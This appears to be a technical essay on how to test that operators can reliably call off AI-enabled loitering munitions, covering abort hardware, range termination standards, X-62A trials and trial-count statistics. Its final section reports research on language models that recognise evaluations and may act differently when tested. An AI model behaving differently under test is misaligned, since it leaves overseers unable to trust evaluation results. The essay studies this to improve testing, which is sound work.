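Testers can easily overlook the power supply. When the munition pulls up hard, the motors that move its fins draw a burst of current. If the abort unit uses the same battery, the voltage may drop far enough to restart the unit mid-abort. The unit could pass every bench test and still fail this way in flight, so testers should include aborts with a cold, nearly empty battery.

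A builder may also save space by running the abort program on the mission computer's processor. The abort program then competes with the mission software for memory and computing time, and heavy video data could delay the abort command. Testers can command aborts over the busiest scenes in the operational profile, and again after freezing or overloading the learned software. The Department of Defense recommends this sort of "failure path testing", in which testers feed a system invalid inputs, cut its network connections or exhaust its memory to see whether it fails safely.

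A shared sensor can also undo the separation between the simple program and the learned software. The simple program has to determine which way is up, and if both use the same motion sensor, one bad reading could make both fail. Testers can feed false readings into the sensor connection during a simulated dive before trying the same fault in flight.

Testers must also check that an aborted munition stays aborted. The requirement allows another attack after a new order, so the design must include a way to re-arm the munition, which a fault might trigger. A brief loss of power could erase the abort unit's record of the command. The mission computer could restart and resume its attack on the last target it stored. After a successful abort, testers should cause both faults and replay the original attack order to check that the munition rejects it.

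Finally, the munition needs somewhere safe to go. A climb uses energy, and over a large town with an almost flat battery there may be no empty ground within reach. Engineers can calculate how far the munition can fly from each height and battery level, and testers can fly the hardest cases to check the calculation. If some places have no safe end state, even an abort path that works perfectly cannot fix this. The commander would have to keep the munition away from those places or make it turn back with more power in reserve.

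### Flight termination systems on test ranges

Test ranges have long used flight termination systems to stop weapons that go astray. These systems end a test vehicle's flight on command, for example by breaking up a rocket motor or forcing the control surfaces into a position that makes an aircraft fall. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common rules for these systems at US ranges. The rules apply whenever a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system.

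The reliability target is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, meaning the evidence should support a failure rate no higher than one in 1,000. Showing this by repetition alone would take about 3,000 consecutive terminations without a failure, which the ranges do not require. They consider the target met if the builder complies with the standard's design rules, component tests, and preflight checks of the whole system. The builder must also submit an analysis that predicts the reliability, partly from failure rates of electronic parts.

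Under the design rules, the termination system must still work if any other system on the vehicle fails, and its main power source must be independent. With a few exceptions, such as antennas, no single fault may disable it. The builder must show this with a fault tree or a similar analysis, and must also consider bent connector pins and unplanned electrical paths. The radio link needs a margin of 12 decibels, about 16 times the minimum signal power. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination.

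Similarly, a separate team has to verify the software, and processors must meet their time limits under a test that represents the heaviest load. The analysis has to include hardware faults that corrupt the software, such as a flipped bit in memory or an input buffer that stops refreshing and leaves the processor reading old data. A proof of the code would normally miss these faults because it assumes the hardware works.

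RCC 319 is a good model for an abort unit, but its figure of 0.999 is a prediction based on design rules and component tests. The prediction depends on the assumption that engineers have identified the important failure modes. That assumption is easier to accept for a radio receiver and a small charge than for a system that includes learned software.

A munition's termination system also provides no evidence about whether its operator's abort works. Builders normally fit the system to test vehicles and leave it off the weapons that go to troops. Even during tests, it has its own receiver and batteries, and range safety staff control it from their own console. They check the whole system, normally within three days before flight, and do a radio check in the last hour, whereas a soldier's munition may have spent two years in a storage container.

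Range termination also differs in its outcome. It is irrevocable, which removes the problem of re-arming, and the vehicle only has to fall inside an area the range has evacuated, whereas there is no such area around a target in a village.

If the munition does not respond to the operator's abort command and range safety staff then bring it down, the flight ends safely, but the testers have to record a failed abort. If range safety staff step in before the operator has tried to abort, the flight gives no result for the abort command.

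Some of the evidence could carry over if the builder kept the termination receiver in the fielded weapon and connected it to the operator's control. But the council warns that parts qualified for one vehicle are not necessarily qualified for another, or for a different position in the same vehicle. Testers would still have to try the whole path with the operator's own radio.

### The X-62A and the switch nobody used

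The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it made 21 test flights under the control of machine-learning software between December 2022 and September 2023, in a programme run with the research agency DARPA. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during those flights, an average of roughly 5,000 per flight. In simulated dogfights, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

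The aircraft had two separate protections. One was a runtime monitor, which the team calls "safety trips". According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged for the machine-learning software. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly get better. He rated every flight low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

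This is a strong argument for keeping the monitor separate from the learned software. Because the two were separate, the team could rewrite the software repeatedly without putting two decades of evidence about the monitor in doubt.

The other protection was a switch that let the safety pilots disengage the AI themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to use it during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the AI, although a pilot would also not have needed the switch if a safety trip had acted first. It provides no evidence about how well the switch works in a dogfight, because nobody tried it in one.

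Pilots may well have checked the switch in calmer flight, but that would confirm only that the connection works, not what happens when the AI disengages in the middle of a hard turn, a second away from another aircraft. To test the override on demand, the team would have to choose moments for disengagement in advance, including some during hard manoeuvres, and record how long the aircraft took to reach a safe path each time.

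There have been more opportunities since. In April 2026 the X-62A flew 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). A parallel experiment evaluated updated safety constraints, meant to keep autonomous software within limits that operators set. If an update changes the monitor itself, the monitor's earlier record becomes weaker evidence. In July DARPA (2026) announced flights of a standard F-16 with an added kit that lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. A fleet of these aircraft could produce a useful number of planned disengagements.

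The results would still not transfer directly to a loitering munition, because the X-62A's monitor can give control to a pilot in the cockpit, whereas the munition has to reach a safe end state with no one on board.

### The costs of a separate path

Builders have reasonable objections to adding a separate path, starting with weight. A small munition has little room for another receiver, battery and circuit board, and the extra weight shortens its flight or shrinks its warhead. The ranges have faced the same problem, and RCC 319 lets them approve less duplication on small vehicles case by case. For remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, it accepts a single independent termination path with the normal control link as the backup, provided that the normal link cannot override the independent path. The builder of a munition could similarly add one small abort unit instead of duplicating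 every component. That would still shorten the flight somewhat, and the buyer has to decide whether a more dependable abort is worth it.

An extra receiver gives hackers another way in, but the abort unit can be much simpler than the mission computer because it only has to stop the munition. An intruder who took it over could stop the munition but not give it a new target. Its small program is also easier to prove correct. The Department of Defense counts security among the benefits of runtime monitors because they can check commands and counter corrupted code. The builder must make sure that the new circuit does not also provide a route into the mission computer.

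The objection about the radio link is harder to answer. If both designs use the same link, jamming or a hill can block the abort command in either. A second link on another frequency would help against some interference but add weight. The builder could also have the abort unit stop the attack automatically when it loses contact. The Range Commanders Council allows a version of this in which termination starts only after both the normal and the independent links have failed, and it warns designers to look for faults that would keep the vehicle from detecting the loss. An unnecessary termination on a range wastes a test vehicle, but in combat it could spare an enemy target, so a commander might prefer to accept that some aborts will not get through.

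## How many trials are needed

The munition's buyer wants testers to show with 95% confidence that aborts work in at least 99% of cases. Testers can calculate the number of trials needed from those two percentages if every trial has the same chance of success and no result affects the next. If either assumption fails, they need more trials than the calculation gives.

### The zero-failure test

In a zero-failure test, testers run a fixed number of abort trials, and the munition passes only if all of them succeed. If each abort succeeds with probability R, n in a row succeed with probability Rⁿ. A munition with R = 0.99 passes a 100-trial test about 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that R is above 0.99. The same munition passes a 299-trial test only 4.95% of the time.

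The test has to be long enough that a munition right at the limit passes with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln R, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which testers round up to 299.

| Reliability to show | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
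|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Because ln 0.05 is almost −3, the number of trials needed is close to 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore requires about ten times as many trials.

Lowering the confidence level saves much less. At 80% confidence the munition needs 161 clean trials instead of 299, but a munition exactly at the limit would then pass one time in five instead of one time in 20. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) asks planners to give the sample size for each test and, where appropriate, its confidence and power (the chance that a good weapon passes), but does not set a level for either. Programmes on the department's main acquisition route must also state by Milestone B, the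 decision to start full development, how many test articles they will buy, so someone has to calculate the number of trials before there is a finished munition to test.

### Good weapons that fail the test

A zero-failure test can reject weapons that exceed the requirement. A munition whose aborts work 99.9% of the time has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet it passes the 299-trial test only about 74% of the time. One whose aborts work 99.5% of the time passes only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a munition must fail no more than about once in 2,800 aborts, which is about 1/28 of the allowed rate.

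The buyer can allow a few failures but require more trials. In each test below, a munition that aborts on command 99% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 99.9% munition passes | Chance that a 99.5% munition passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

Allowing one failure is probably worth the extra 174 trials if the builder expects to reach 99.9%. It does little for the 99.5% munition, because distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes a lot of data. That munition needs about 1,940 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed, to have a better than 80% chance of passing, so improving it is usually cheaper.

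The buyer must fix the number of allowed failures before the test starts. Otherwise the builder can respond to each failure by trying again. A munition that succeeds in 99% of trials has about a 14% chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in three attempts. If testers keep flying it until they have 299 successes in a row, it will eventually pass, after about 1,900 trials on average.

### Confidence bounds when some trials fail

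Commanders need to know more than whether the munition passed. A confidence bound gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. If k of the n trials failed, testers look for the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. Statisticians call the result an exact binomial bound because it uses the actual probability of each number of failures, whereas many textbook formulas approximate these probabilities with a bell curve.

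The difference between the exact bound and the usual bell-curve formula matters most when failures are rare. Suppose one abort in 299 fails. The observed failure rate is 0.33%, but the exact upper bound is about 1.6%, so the testers have not shown that the munition meets the requirement. The bell-curve formula gives a bound of about 0.9%, which would wrongly count as a pass. With no failures, it gives a bound of zero even after only three trials, wrongly implying that aborts never fail.

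### Stopping early

Testers often have a fair idea of the result long before the last trial, and a sequential test lets them stop early under a rule they set in advance. The classic version compares two hypotheses about the munition, for example that it fails one abort in 1,000 or one in 100. After each trial, testers calculate how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under the other, and they stop when the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in either direction.

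A failed abort is ten times as likely with the bad munition, so each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of "bad" by 10. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The munition passes after 332 trials with no failures, or after 587 trials with one failure. It fails the test if two aborts fail within the first 179 trials. One early failure doesn't end the test, because it brings the ratio to no more than 10 to 1.

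This rule keeps the chance of passing the bad munition, and the chance of failing the good one, at 5% or less. A fixed-length test with the same limits needs 628 trials. The sequential test takes a little over 400 on average if the munition is good, and it rejects a bad munition within 179 trials slightly more than half the time. But a test whose length depends on chance is hard to run at a range that has booked aircraft and crews for six weeks, and a munition that falls between the two descriptions can take a long time to test. Testers usually set a maximum length, which changes the error rates a little, so they have to recalculate those rates.

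### Counting earlier evidence

The 95% in these tests is a classical confidence level. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for driverless cars, this means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The 95% is easy to misread as the probability that the munition meets the requirement. A Bayesian test does give that probability, but testers must first state their prior, which is what they believed before the trials.

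If testers start by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, they need 298 clean trials instead of 299. A larger reduction requires real evidence. Suppose all 200 aborts in the builder's developmental testing worked. If testers count these fully, they need only 98 more. If they count each one as half a trial, because engineers rather than soldiers flew the munition, they need 198 more.

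The Department of Defense encourages this approach. Its 2024 instruction on operational testing calls better sequential testing with Bayesian or similar methods "critical" to planning tests efficiently. It also requires a formal process for deciding which earlier data count, including a check on whether later hardware or software changes have affected data that testers have already accepted. If the 200 aborts took place before the builder fitted stronger fins, testers can learn little from them about how fast the munition pulls up now.

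Half weight is a judgement, and another tester might choose a tenth. Researchers including Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have developed conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this guesswork. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) sets out the reasoning. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. They may be able to justify a partial one, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

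For a clean test of the munition, the least favourable prior is easy to find. It puts the engineers' 80% at exactly one failure in 1,000, the worst rate their statement permits. It puts the other 20% just above one in 100, because a bad munition is most likely to survive the trials undetected if it is only slightly too bad. After n clean trials, the probability that the munition meets the requirement is then at least

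0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

which reaches 95% at n = 173. The number depends heavily on the engineers' confidence.

| Confidence, before the trials, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 aborts fail | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the bottom row, engineers who are already 95% sure that the munition is excellent need no trials. This makes the method risky, because a builder who claims high confidence can save a great deal of money on testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the same effect as an advantage, since it could cut the test driving required for a driverless car to a feasible amount when confidence in the car is already fairly high. The reviewer should spend as much time on the source of the 80% as on the trials.

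The builder can support the 80% for a separate abort path with a fault tree, a timing analysis and a proof. A reviewer might reasonably accept no more than 50% for the integrated design, and at that level the method requires more trials than the classical test.

A single failed abort also sets the test back far more than one might expect, because the engineers' statement is compatible with a munition that never fails, and one failure rules that munition out. If the least favourable prior put the whole 80% on such a munition, the failure eliminates all of it. To keep any benefit from their statement, engineers must also argue for a lower limit on the failure rate, for instance that no real munition fails less than once in 10,000 aborts. Even with that limit, one failure increases the test from 173 trials to 621, compared with 473 in the classical test.

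The basic method assumes that trials are independent, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to trials that may not be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that uses the method to plan the gradual fielding of driverless cars. Their use is limited at first and expands as failure-free operation builds confidence. An army could likewise use the munition only in open country at first, where a failed abort is less likely to kill bystanders. However, a hundred successful aborts over fields would provide little evidence about whether the image recogniser slows an abort over a crowded street.

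### How many weapons real programmes fire

Missile programmes rarely get near these numbers. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, the original plan for the Army's new long-range guided rocket had 14 test rockets, plus spares and simulation. DOT&E found the testing so far insufficient to assess the rocket "with statistical confidence", and when it approved a revised plan in September 2025, it told the Army to pay for more rockets. It attached almost the same condition to the Army's Precision Strike Missile, according to its report *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*.

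The AIM-9X, an air-to-air missile, had a fuller test programme. DOT&E's *AIM-9X* lists 20 attempted live firings for one software version, along with 7,170 simulation runs and 561 flights in which the missile stayed attached to the aircraft. DOT&E judged this adequate. For a later software version, it said the programme lacked the resources to plan enough live firings to test two new capabilities.

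Like the loitering munition, the Small Diameter Bomb II, a glide bomb, has a data link through which its users can track and control it after release. In fiscal year 2022 the Navy made eight of ten planned releases from the F-35B, and all eight were successful, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II* records that four missions with the F/A-18E/F a year earlier were all unsuccessful. Combining the two years would give eight successes in 12, which does not represent either aircraft's results.

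The table shows the most that each number of firings could establish if every one succeeded.

| Weapon | Live firings or releases | Highest reliability that a clean record would show at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small Diameter Bomb II from the F-35B, 2022 | 8 | 69% |
| Long-range guided rocket, original plan | 14 | 81% |
| AIM-9X, one software version | 20 | 86% |

None of these programmes fired enough weapons to show even 90% reliability, which takes 29 firings without a failure. Real records also contain failures. The Navy's new anti-radar missile succeeded in one of three tests in fiscal year 2025, and range safety staff terminated one of the other two missiles after release, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*. The Navy then postponed further firings until it had dealt with the problems.

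Equipment breakdowns can also shrink a test. When the Army tested a new air-defence launcher in 2024, it completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the reload vehicles kept breaking down. DOT&E also had to judge the launcher's effectiveness from two live missile flights, because the Army had not accredited the missile simulation and the simulation failed in most engagements. The programme closest to the loitering munition is a family of small drones that aircraft launch to find, deceive or attack air defences. The Army cancelled its operational demonstration, planned for summer 2024, because the technology was immature.

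Unlike these firings, a successful abort does not destroy the munition. If the builder makes a test version that has an inert warhead and can land, testers can reuse it and might fit ten dives into each flight, so 299 trials would take 30 flights. But ten dives in one flight share a battery, a radio and the weather, so they provide less evidence than ten dives on separate days.

### Failure rates too low to test

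Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot show extremely low failure rates. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers software that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours, such as the software that controls a passenger aircraft. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours, and even if none failed, the test would not give 95% confidence that the software met the requirement.

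Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of two versions to estimate how often both would fail. Two abort paths that each work 99% of the time would both fail in one abort in 10,000 if they failed independently, but like the two receivers on one battery, they may share a weakness, such as a mistake in the specification that both teams followed. To show by trials alone that the paths fail together in at most one abort in 10,000, testers would need 29,956 clean trials of the pair, as many as for a single path with that failure rate.

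Bev Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers know nothing beforehand, a clean record gives only about an even chance of another clean record of the same length. With the flat prior used above, the probability that the next m aborts all succeed after n clean trials is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

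After 299 trials without a failed abort, the chance that the next 299 also succeed is 300/599, or about 50%. If operators call off 500 attacks in the munition's first year, the chance that every abort works is 300/800, or 37.5%. At least one abort will therefore probably fail that year, even though the munition has met its requirement.

An abort function does not need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls, so the argument applies to it less severely. A team that flew ten realistic abort trials a day, 250 days a year, could show 99% reliability in six weeks and 99.9% in about 14 months if none failed. Showing 99.99% would take 12 years, during which the builder would replace the software many times. The practical limit for flight trials is therefore around 99.9%, and only for a munition that survives its tests. If every trial used up a weapon, as in the missile programmes, testers would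 struggle to show 90%.

The buyer has to compare that limit with the harm from failed aborts. With 500 timely abort commands a year, the expected number of failures is five a year at 99% reliability, one every two years at 99.9%, and one every 20 years at 99.99%. A buyer who cannot accept one failure every two years will have to rely partly on analysis, as the test ranges do for their termination systems. The test report should then give the failure rate the trials support separately from the lower rate the engineers predict, so that a commander can see how much of the evidence comes from test flights.

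## When repeated trials give false confidence

The figure of 299 clean trials comes from a formula that assumes every abort attempt is independent and has the same chance of failing. For the result to hold, testers must also be able to tell a failed abort from a successful one, and the munition must behave on the range as it will in combat. Stochastic or learned software can break any of these assumptions, and the test record may still look clean.

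### Trials that succeed or fail together

Two trials are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help testers predict the result of the other. Ten dummy attacks in one flight probably aren't independent, because they share the battery, radio, weather and whatever the mission computer has stored since it started. If the software picks its random seed at power-on, one unlucky seed could affect all ten dives. A learned recogniser can also make the results dependent. If low sun on wet roofs makes it report hundreds of objects, and this slows the abort in the integrated design, the abort will be slow on every dive over those roofs that morning.

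*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a more general reason why software failures cluster. The inputs that make a program fail can form a connected region, and a system in operation may move through that region step by step, failing several times before leaving it.

Suppose testers make 30 flights with ten dummy attacks each, and all 300 aborts work. If the aborts are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1.0%. If the ten aborts in a flight always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

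Most real tests fall somewhere in between. The intra-flight correlation, ρ, is 0 if the aborts in a flight are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. One abort with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the number of failures in a flight of m aborts has variance

m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p) = m·p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is what m independent aborts would give, and the second comes from the pairs of aborts that share a flight. Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters, and applies it to collections that include several texts by the same writer. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

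| Intra-flight correlation | Design effect | Independent trials that 300 aborts are worth | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

The three middle rows are approximations because they use the design effect, which describes how widely results spread. The bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which varies with the pattern of failures. In the least favourable pattern with a correlation of 0.5, most flights have no failures and about half the aborts fail in the rest. An exact calculation for that pattern gives a bound of 5.0%. If each flight's failure rate instead follows a beta distribution, a common model for varying rates, the bound is 3.4%. The approximation errs slightly on the safe side here.

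Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures that could cluster. They can look for indirect signs in measurements such as the time from command to pull-up. If the flight averages have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, and the times within each flight do too, half of the variance lies between flights and the correlation is 0.5. Failures may cluster less strongly than response times, but a high correlation in response times suggests that the aborts in a flight have something in common.

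Testers usually fix this by spreading the trials over more flights. If the correlation between dives on the same flight is 0.5, they need 299 flights to show 99% reliability with one dive per flight, about 200 with three, or about 165 with ten. Even if the munition could make a thousand dives per flight, they would need about 150 flights.

Testers could also restart the munition before every dive. Salako and Zhao accept that it can be reasonable to assume independence when demands on a system are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset in between. But the Patriot battery at Dhahran would have passed a test that restarted it before each trial. Restarts make trials more independent but less like real use, so some flights should last as long as the munition can stay in the air.

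Salako and Zhao also show how much a mistaken assumption of independence can cost. They use a model in which x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that one failure follows directly after another. The probability of n successes in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

A munition that fails to abort 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 trials in a row if the trials are independent. That chance rises to 22% if half of all failures are immediately followed by another, and to 73% if nine in ten are.

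They propose including the doubt about independence in the calculation. For a simplified version, take the engineers from the earlier Bayesian example, who were 80% confident that the munition was excellent and needed 173 clean trials to reach 95%. Suppose they now assign 5%, out of the 20% they had given to a bad munition, to the possibility that the munition is slightly too bad and that all its trials succeed or fail together. After 173 clean trials their confidence is 90%, and it never rises above about 91%, however many more trials they run. A bad munition of that kind would produce a clean record 99% of the time, so a clean record is hardly evidence against it. The engineers would have to reduce their doubt about independence in other ways, for example by using different munitions on different days.

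### Failure rates that depend on conditions

The trial formula uses a single failure rate, which is really an average:

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of attacks × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose the munition's aborts fail only when an enemy jams the radio during the final dive, and that half of them fail then. If jammed final dives make up 2% of the trials, the failure rate in testing is 2% × 50% = 1%. If they make up 30% of combat use, the rate in combat is 15%. Of 500 timely abort commands a year in combat, 75 would fail, rather than the five expected from the test rate.

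In 300 trials with that mix, six are jammed final dives and about three of those aborts fail. The upper confidence bound for three failures in 300 is about 2.6%, far below the 15% failure rate that troops will experience. The bound allows for chance variation within the mix of conditions the testers flew, but not for a different mix. If the range doesn't permit jamming, all 300 aborts succeed and the munition passes.

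Testers can spot the problem if they recorded the conditions of each trial. If three failures were scattered at random over 300 trials, the chance that all three would occur in the six jammed dives is about one in 223,000. The testers can then recalculate the average with the combat shares, which gives 0.3 × 3/6 = 15%. This figure is rough because three failures in six trials are compatible with a true failure rate in jammed dives of 12% to 88%. The combat failure rate could therefore be from 4% to 26%, and the testers need many more jammed dives to narrow it down.

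A difference between conditions can also look like correlation. If testers jam the radio for whole flights at a time, failures will cluster in a few flights, and an analyst who ignores the jamming will find a high intra-flight correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models that grade answers. Two models seemed to have much more strongly correlated judgments than the others until the analysis treated correct and incorrect answers separately. The distinction matters because extra flights with the same mix of conditions would reduce the effect of correlation but would not correct an unrepresentative mix.

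Conventional weapons have this problem too. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. A single overall jam rate would mislead soldiers in all four places. But an armourer knows why sand jams a rifle, and can guess that a dusty road will also cause some jamming.

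Testers have much less basis for predicting which conditions matter when the software is learned. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing warns that AI models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are "difficult-to-anticipate". Nobody chose the features that the munition's recogniser uses, so testers can't list the scenes it will handle badly. Wet roofs and low sun might each be harmless alone but together slow an abort by half a second. Testers who vary one condition at a time would never see that delay.

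The manual calls for an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set has to include examples unlike the training data, and it should grow over time. The manual also suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether the test omits combinations of features that occur in operations. The second check would show that wet roofs at sunset were missing, but only if someone had recorded both wetness and the height of the sun.

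An enemy can make this problem worse by changing how often each condition occurs. Nobody can trigger a purely random one-in-a-hundred fault on demand, but if half of all aborts fail in a particular condition, an enemy who discovers that condition can create it repeatedly. An enemy may also block aborts without intending to. A jammer that protects a convoy by cutting the munition's video link will also block a command to spare the bus behind it. An enemy might also use a decoy to lure the munition towards a school, hoping that the operator will be unable to call it off. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that hacking, false signals and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

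Testers can respond by deliberately searching for conditions in which the system fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the evidence from such a search with that from routine trials. Suppose a team of attackers would find a failure in nine out of ten bad systems but in only one out of ten good ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the system is good go up ninefold. It would take about 4,400 routine trials without a failure to shift the odds as much between a system that fails once in 1,000 trials and one that fails half as often. The search provides no evidence if it breaks good and bad systems equally often. For instance, testers cannot learn which munition has the better abort by using a jammer powerful enough to block any radio on the market.

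Failures from a deliberate search don't belong in the overall failure rate, because the team went looking for them. The test report can list them separately, with the conditions that caused them, so that a commander knows when the 99% figure does not hold.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The buyer's requirement rules out a strike, a crash near the target and a second attack without a new order. With a simple abort unit, this is enough to judge nearly every case, because the munition levels its wings and climbs each time. If learned software steers the abort, the same command at the same height may produce a different flight path each time. The munition might climb straight out on one flight, while on the next it might climb, turn back towards the target for three seconds, and then fly away. That turn could be the start of a second attack or just clumsy flying.

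A few such cases can decide the result. If 296 of 300 aborts are clear successes and four include a turn back, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% if the four count as successes and about 3.0% if they count as failures. Kaur argues more generally that a failure rate depends on the system, test procedure, scoring rule, assumed threat and sampling method together, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the system stays the same.

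Testers should therefore write the scoring rules before the first flight and include a separate category for disputed cases. If some runs still end in ways the rules don't cover, testers can report the bound twice, once counting those runs as failures and once as successes. Ideally, the people who score the recordings don't know how many more failures the munition can have and still pass.

A trial does not test the abort command if the munition is already pulling up when the command arrives. This can happen when the learned tracker loses the target a moment before the operator presses abort. The recording then looks like a successful abort, though the command had no effect. If this happens in 30 of 300 dives, only 270 trials remain and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The loss is small, but whoever decides which trials to exclude should see only the part of the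 recording before the command, so that they are not tempted to exclude failed aborts.

Scorers also make mistakes. If they overlook one failed abort in five, a munition with a 1% failure rate will appear to fail only 0.8% of the time, and the zero-failure test needs 373 trials instead of 299. Running an automatic scorer several times on each recording helps less than getting independent judgments, because its errors tend to repeat. The design effect applies here too, so five judgments with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

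### Weapons that could recognise a test

A test predicts combat performance only if the weapon behaves the same way in the test as in combat. The munition's image recogniser may perform differently on a range because of the painted target boards and empty roads, not because it detects that it is being tested. Testers can treat this like any other failure rate that depends on conditions.

Systems built on language models raise a different problem, because many of these models can tell when someone is evaluating them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, since questions that worked well on one could do little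 better than chance on another.

The study measured success with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The models were answering a direct question, so the scores don't show whether a model considers, unprompted, that it might be in a test, or acts differently as a result.

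The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which recognising a test and changing behaviour could diverge substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For now, if a system recognises a test, that is a reason to check its behaviour more carefully, but it does not prove that the test results are wrong.

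The concern applies to weapons in which a language model reads orders, plans a mission or coordinates a group of munitions. Such a model might come across the name of a test range, an exercise call sign or a status message about an inert warhead. The Department of Defense's manual does not yet cover such models.

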